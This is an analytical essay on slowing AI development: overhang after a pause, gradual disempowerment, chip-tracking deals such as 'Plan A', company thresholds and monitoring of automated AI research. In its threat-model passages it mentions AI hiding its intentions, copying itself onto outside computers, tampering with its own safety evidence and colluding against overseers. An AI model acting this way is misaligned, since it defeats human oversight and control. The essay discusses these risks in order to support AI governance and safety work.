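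Nuclear engineering also gives a reason to think a slower pace could help. Most neutrons from fission appear almost instantly, and in a typical reactor a generation of them lasts about a ten-thousandth of a second. If each generation were 0.1% larger than the last, the reaction would grow more than 20,000-fold in a second. But a small share of the neutrons, under 1%, emerge seconds or more later. If the reactor can't sustain its reaction without these delayed neutrons, they stretch the average generation to around a tenth of a second. The reaction then grows by about 1% a second, slowly enough for operators to insert control rods. If a minimum generation time slowed AI development in the same way, people could cross the threshold of self-sustaining progress and still have time to stop.

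The reply works for a threshold in the speed of self-improvement, but less well for a threshold in what an AI can do. One modest improvement might let a system hide its intentions or copy itself onto outside computers, and a six-month interval before the next improvement would not help if people had already lost control. The comparison with chimpanzees gives some reason to think that such thresholds exist. Careful testing in a sealed environment could reveal some of them early, although the Hugging Face incident suggests that the environment may not stay sealed.

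### Chips that accumulate during a pause

A pause could also make the next step larger, because developers could then use all the chips that had piled up. This is the overhang that critics of a pause fear most. Forethought's estimates of yearly progress, 4.5-fold from training compute and threefold from better algorithms, give a rough idea of its size. Suppose a two-year pause stops work on both algorithms and training, but the compute available for the largest run keeps growing at the same rate.

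| | Gain over the two years |
|---|---|
| Without a pause | (4.5 × 3)² ≈ 180-fold |
| With a pause, in the first run afterwards | 4.5² ≈ 20-fold |

The 20-fold jump equals about 14 months of normal progress, and it would arrive all at once. AI would still be about ten months behind where it would have been without the pause. Society would have gained time but lost the chance to learn from the systems that developers would have built along the way.

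*Against "argument from overhang risk"* objects that critics treat this side effect as larger than the main effect of pausing without showing that it is. In the calculation, the rebound erases only part of the delay. *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple possibilities, that progress catches up with its old path or that it only resumes at its old rate, and suggests that the truth lies between them.

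There is little historical evidence for a complete rebound after a pause. For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs for technologies whose progress had stopped for an outside reason and then jumped back to its earlier trend. The closest match was the land speed record. The Second World War interrupted record attempts, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Rapid progress resumed in 1963, when someone first broke the record in a jet-powered car, but it lasted only about two years and never quite reached the old trend. A discussion of the search adds the US navy between the world wars as a possible example, although most other great powers' navies show no such pattern.

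Heninger suggests several reasons why rebounds are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, for example, American scientists halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and strict rules replaced the ban the next year. Investors and talented people also leave a field that seems to have no future. Makers of an important input may develop it more slowly when they lose a major customer, and AI companies buy so many chips that a pause would probably hurt chip development.

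These reasons apply less well to a short pause that everyone expects to end, and chips already in data centres wouldn't disappear. Unlike cars and ships, AI could also help design its successors once work resumed. The danger is real but manageable if a limit on the speed of development replaces the pause. Developers would then have to release the accumulated gains in small steps, which would give them the systems of intermediate power that a sudden restart would skip.

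If Byrnes is right about how little compute the algorithm for brain-like AGI needs, the overhang already exists, whether or not anyone pauses LLMs. Slowing LLMs alone could even make the eventual jump larger, because neuroscientists might find the algorithm while the best AI in use was weaker. But slower LLM progress would also mean less help from AI in finding the algorithm. Which effect would be larger depends on whether AI systems or people are more likely to make the discovery.

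### Losing control without a jump

Slow progress could avoid every sudden event and still end badly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human participation. About 60% of American national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. People exercise deliberate control by voting and choosing what to buy, but the need for their work protects them even when they aren't trying to control anything.

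If AI took over this work, companies that kept people in charge would lose to competitors that didn't, and governments would face similar pressure from rival states. People could lose control without any AI seeking power or deceiving anyone. Fixing one part of the system could also weaken another. For example, if the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would be richer, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues consider rules that limit AI's influence mostly a stopgap, because the more wealth people give up by following a rule, the stronger their incentive to evade it.

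In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson answers that human owners of capital would still receive its income, and AI could invest it for them. Most people might lose power to a small elite, but it's harder to see why political leaders and company owners would let themselves lose it too if truthful AI advisers warned them. He guesses that humanity is about ten times less likely to lose all power this way, with AI technically under control, than to suffer either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals. A slow decline would also give people time to understand the problem and correct it. He also doesn't think handing decisions to AI is necessarily bad if the AI makes better decisions and acts in people's interests.

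His reply makes the disempowerment of everyone less plausible, but it gives little reassurance to people who own no capital. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, whereas someone who lives entirely on investments or state payments depends on whoever protects that income. Good advice might not be enough for the elite either. In a discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's co-authors gives the example of states in an arms race. Even if each state had a perfectly loyal AI diplomat, the diplomats might fail to agree, or might invent new ways to threaten one another.

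Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, also criticises scenarios of smooth decline from a sociological perspective, because they include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out organised resistance and conflict. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. For example, a rumour that a bank will fail can cause the failure by making customers withdraw their money. The expectation of superintelligence could therefore provoke a sudden political upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", even if AI improved smoothly.

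Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance and argue that AI-powered policing could stop protests before they became effective, but Jedlička is right that they can't assume people will remain passive for decades. Slow change would give opponents time to organise while employers and armies still needed them. It could also give rival states time to become frightened and act rashly. A limit on AI capabilities wouldn't determine which of these happened, because companies could go on replacing people with the AI they already had.

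## Whether anyone could keep the pace slow

To keep AI development at a chosen pace, people would have to notice dangerous progress in time, control the resources developers need, get rivals to accept the same limits, and still be able to judge the research once AI does most of it. These conditions are hard to meet even for LLMs, which developers train in enormous data centres, and all of them would be harder to meet for a brain-like system that needed few chips.

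| Condition | LLMs in large data centres | Brain-like system on a few chips |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices dangerous progress | Companies can measure it, and auditors could check | It may look unimpressive until shortly before superintelligence |
| Someone controls the inputs | Few firms make the chips, and the data centres are hard to hide | Gaming computers or a small cluster may be enough |
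| Rivals accept the limits | A small number of companies, mostly American and Chinese | Possibly tens of thousands of groups worldwide |
| Overseers can judge the work | Possible while people stay closely involved | Its abilities could change after every test |

### Noticing dangerous progress

Companies use their newest models for their own research before anyone outside sees them, so an intelligence explosion could begin out of public view. Chan and colleagues say that existing reporting rules either don't properly cover this internal use or don't specify what companies must measure. They propose standard reports to governments and outside auditors on how much of the research AI does, how quickly algorithms are improving, and what goes wrong with internal models. Governments could also require independent tests before a company uses a new model internally, or station auditors inside the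 company, as American regulators station inspectors at nuclear power plants.

Some companies have set their own thresholds. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), AI research counts as automated if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. It also counts if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress and the trend points to further acceleration.

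In July 2026 the company clarified that a steady pace doesn't meet this second test, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Suppose AI made researchers three times as productive while new ideas became three times as hard to find. Progress would continue at its old pace, so the test would not be met, even though the company now depended on AI for most of its progress. The revision makes sense if the aim is to detect self-sustaining acceleration, but it gives little warning beforehand.

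Outsiders can't easily check such judgements. Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed an earlier version of the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult". It later rated the risk from Mythos 5.1 as low, because the model remained well below the level of the company's human researchers. After METR's later assessment, Cotra thought the company had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, its developer would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects developers to act on an obvious danger that their thresholds miss.

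OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks abilities including self-improvement. Once a model reaches the level the company calls "Critical", the framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. But *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that no outside organisation tested GPT-5.5 for self-improvement, although outsiders did test its biological and hacking abilities.

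*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a paper from the Washington think tank IFP, suggests that when companies cross a threshold, the government should give them incentives to move staff and chips from automated AI research to useful applications or safety work. This wouldn't require a complete stop, and AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

These measures probably wouldn't catch a brain-like system early. Chan and colleagues would apply the strictest reporting rules to companies whose systems are among the best at AI research or above some meaningful level of ability at it. A start-up whose program could only recognise objects and steer a robot would meet neither condition. To get any warning, regulators would have to look at how quickly such a program learned new skills, and how much data and compute it used, while it was still worse than an LLM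 at nearly everything.

### Finding the chips

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has published an unusually detailed proposal for controlling the pace, called *AI 2040*. It recommends Plan A, a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 in the project's scenario.

Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of AI chips. This is feasible because only a few companies design the chips and few factories can make them. The governments trace existing chips through sales records and the huge electricity use of data centres, then move them to licensed sites that inspectors from both countries can monitor. The monitoring technology would take a year or two to develop. Both countries then set a ceiling on AI capabilities and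 raise it together. In the mid-2030s they pause with AI at about the level of the most brilliant people, and use it to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

The plan assumes that each government will cheat if it can. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. That estimate would not hold for an algorithm that needed much less compute. Suppose a group hid chips with just 1.5% of the computing power that trained GPT-6 Astra, and that Astra's training took 100 days:

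| Training run | Time on the hidden chips |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 18 years |
| Brain-like AGI, at the central estimate for a human lifetime | 4 days |
| Brain-like AGI, at Byrnes's guess | 3.4 hours |

A government that hid 1.5% of a whole country's chips would have far more computing power than this. Alexander accepts that such deals become impossible once someone can train a dangerous AI on the kind of hardware a university owns, because anyone could hide a few machines. He expects ordinary progress in chips and algorithms to make that possible eventually, which is one reason the plan is meant to finish within a decade or two. If Byrnes is right, a single discovery could make it possible at once.

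Consumer chips pose the same problem. Plan A can mostly leave them alone because training a dangerous LLM would take a large share of them. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* considers what would happen if economic growth let one group quietly acquire the equivalent of 5% to 10% of all the consumer hardware of 2026. If production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, governments might have to cap sales or make manufacturers redesign the chips so they can't train AI. If a single gaming computer were enough to train a dangerous AI, the rules would have to cover every such computer, including those people already own.

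### How many groups could train a brain-like system

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicts that once researchers have developed the method, tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. He expects each group to use a handful of data-centre chips, which nobody could realistically track. Knowing where every large data centre is and what it is running would therefore help governments only slightly.

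A commenter on the post estimated in 2025 that 3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly the computing a human brain does in a lifetime, cost about $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. Many companies, universities and wealthy individuals could afford either sum. Another commenter doubted that one or two chips could ever be enough, because a brain relies on a huge number of long-distance connections and chips are much better at arithmetic than at moving data.

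The number of groups that could build such a system also depends on how efficient the first version is. If it needed a thousand times as much computing as a human brain does in a lifetime, as Greenblatt suggests, one training run would cost about $200 million at the 2025 price and use about a third of the compute that went into training GPT-6 Astra. Only governments and large companies could afford that, and the kind of inspectors Plan A proposes could detect it.

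Governments would not have long to regulate. If better algorithms cut the necessary compute threefold a year, as they have for LLMs, the cost would fall from $200 million to $200,000 in a little over six years. With a tenfold cut each year, that fall would take three years, and cheaper chips would shorten both periods. Governments could therefore gain several years when time mattered most by controlling large data centres, but only if they already had the power to inspect and stop a training run when the first version appeared. Greenblatt is probably right that the first version would be inefficient, but nobody knows whether it would be inefficient by a factor of ten or a thousand.

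### Controlling ideas

Governments could also try to slow the discovery and spread of new algorithms. Plan A would deliberately hold back better algorithms so that most progress came from additional chips. It would also make AI research public, so that each country could see the other's work and object to anything dangerous. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports making research public and discusses third-party audits as a more limited alternative.

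Openness would be a serious weakness if someone found an efficient brain-like algorithm, because everyone would learn how it worked. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one critic proposed treating advanced AI research more like nuclear secrets, with security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for spreading results. A defender of the plan answered that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI was and whether developers' safety claims were sound.

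Another participant pointed out that secrecy wouldn't make the deal work either. If inspectors from both countries worked in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn the algorithm, and each could run it on a small number of hidden chips. They would then hold back only if they believed the system was too dangerous for anyone to run. A deal that depends on that belief demands much more than one in which each side can count the other's chips.

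Byrnes thinks it is a waste of time even to discuss regulating researchers who test small models and publish the results. He notes that the US government once restricted exports of an algorithm, but it spread anyway before a court ruled the restrictions unconstitutional. He also worries that campaigns against LLMs help researchers trying to replace LLMs, whom he considers the most dangerous. Those researchers can agree that LLMs are unsafe and present their own work as more controllable.

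His pessimism fits open projects such as the Thousand Brains Project better than it fits private companies. Governments know where to find well-funded companies such as Flourish and Flapping Airplanes, whose investors have a financial reason to keep discoveries secret. Inspectors could at least ask these companies what their systems can learn and how quickly they are improving, though inspections would not help with an algorithm that a graduate student published first.

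A contributor to *AI 2040* prefers a variant that lets algorithmic research continue but tightly restricts the chip supply. The contributor thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many possible futures. It would also leave less hardware for a new algorithm to run on, although it couldn't stop one that needed only a few chips.

### Getting rivals to slow down too

A company can slow itself for a short time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response in August to the Hugging Face incident and to evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level in hacking. OpenAI paused one phase of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold while it tested smaller ones. It said its new security measures had caused great expense and delay. It published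 Astra's safety documentation in September, so the slowdown did not delay that model for long.

Developers find it harder to promise longer delays while competitors keep going. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now argues that if one developer stopped, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace. It still promises to delay a model that crosses its automated-research threshold until it has a strong safety case, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises to delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards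 and its own are weaker.

Byrnes thinks a group that discovered the algorithm for brain-like AGI could deliberately slow its development, but realistically only for months, not years. To do so, it would have to keep the algorithm secret, be far ahead of everyone else, and use its lead for testing. A group eight months ahead would have at most eight months before someone else could set the pace. If the algorithm needed a lot of computing power, the group would have fewer rivals and perhaps a longer lead, but it would still need some agreement with them to go slowly for years.

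Companies that try to agree on a slower pace may face legal trouble. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

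A government can order companies to slow down, but American policy has so far focused on releases. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. That month the Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. These events show that a government can quickly take a model off the market. But a rule about releases doesn't limit how a company uses a model in its own research, where a software intelligence explosion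 would begin.

Chan and colleagues propose going further by limiting how much capabilities may rise within a given period. Governments would also prepare to pause particular workloads in data centres, so that they could stop automated AI research without shutting down everything else. Countries would need ways to verify that others were obeying the same limits. Without such verification, a government that feared a rival's sudden lead might threaten or attack the rival's data centres first.

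The United States and China have taken only small steps in this direction. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

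Chan and colleagues recommend an incident channel as one way to reduce the risk of conflict. But none of these announcements includes limits on capabilities, chip counts or inspections. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, said in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that something like Plan A has a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

### Judging the work

Limits on capability help only if overseers can tell what a system can do. OpenAI's new monitoring aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If it flags a likely breach of an important security boundary and staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the work. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches. Oversight of automated research has already failed, and Chan and colleagues report that recent generations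 of AI have become harder to oversee.

Anthropic also anticipates in its policy that AI might eventually do much of the research behind its own risk assessments. A deceptive system could then tamper with the evidence that people use to decide whether it is safe. Plan A would have AI systems from different companies and countries watch one another, while people investigate anything suspicious and test the security of the data centres. That should work better than letting a system's developer check it alone, but it depends on the systems not cooperating against their overseers. Because the plan does not rely on such measures for superintelligence, it pauses AI development at the level of the best human minds.

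Tests of a brain-like system could go out of date as the system learned. Byrnes also thinks such AI might arrive too late to help make itself safe. He expects that once it was good enough to do useful safety research, it would find inventing superintelligence much easier, because its developers would already be close to building it.

If developers published the algorithm so that outsiders could examine it, thousands of others could also build the system, but if they kept it secret, they would have to judge its safety with little outside help. A small group of independent inspectors, sworn to secrecy, could reduce this problem while only one or two companies had the algorithm.

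### What slowing down costs

A slower pace would delay AI's benefits by an amount that depends on where the limit is. Plan A allows AI to reach the level of the best human minds before pausing development, and its scenario has economies growing by more than 100% in some years. Alexander therefore compares a cure for cancer in 2035 with an uncontrolled superintelligence in 2033, rather than with ordinary life. A limit near today's capabilities would delay the benefits much longer.

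Waiting also leaves the world exposed for longer to dangers that advanced AI might reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. In an invented example, an extra year of safety research at first lowers the risk from AI by 1 percentage point, and this benefit halves every ten years. If each year of waiting adds 0.1 points of other risk, waiting is worthwhile for about 33 years. The example illustrates why Alexander favours a delay of decades rather than centuries.

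Control over the pace would also concentrate power. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules could let a government slow research at every company except a favoured one. Under Plan A, two governments would oversee nearly all the world's AI chips. A reader of the project's announcement argued that politicians who believed in superintelligence would be unlikely to leave it to private companies and might take those companies over. Plan A tries to limit the concentration of power by making the permitted AI systems available to everyone in the world, but its two main governments would still decide which systems to permit.

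Even a modest violation of the limits could give the violator a large advantage if nobody noticed it for a long time. Alexander gives the example of two economies that start at the same size, one growing by 150% a year and the other by 100%. After ten years, the faster one would be about nine times as large as the other.

An agreement that collapsed might leave the world worse off than no agreement. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that Plan A pauses software progress around 2030 while the stock of compute keeps growing, by about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal broke down, companies could run 100 times as many AI researchers in 2033 as in 2030. With λ at 0.8 in the growth equation, software would improve about 40 times as fast as with the 2030 stock of compute. Long training runs and other delays would reduce that figure, but the danger would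 remain serious. The extra chips would also help with safety research, so the risk is greatest if the deal fails before that research has succeeded.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that a crude slowdown would probably be better than none, but that it could use up political support, or a careful developer's lead, before AI reached the most dangerous stage. The essay therefore expects that going from a crude slowdown to a well-managed one would help more than going from no slowdown to a crude one.
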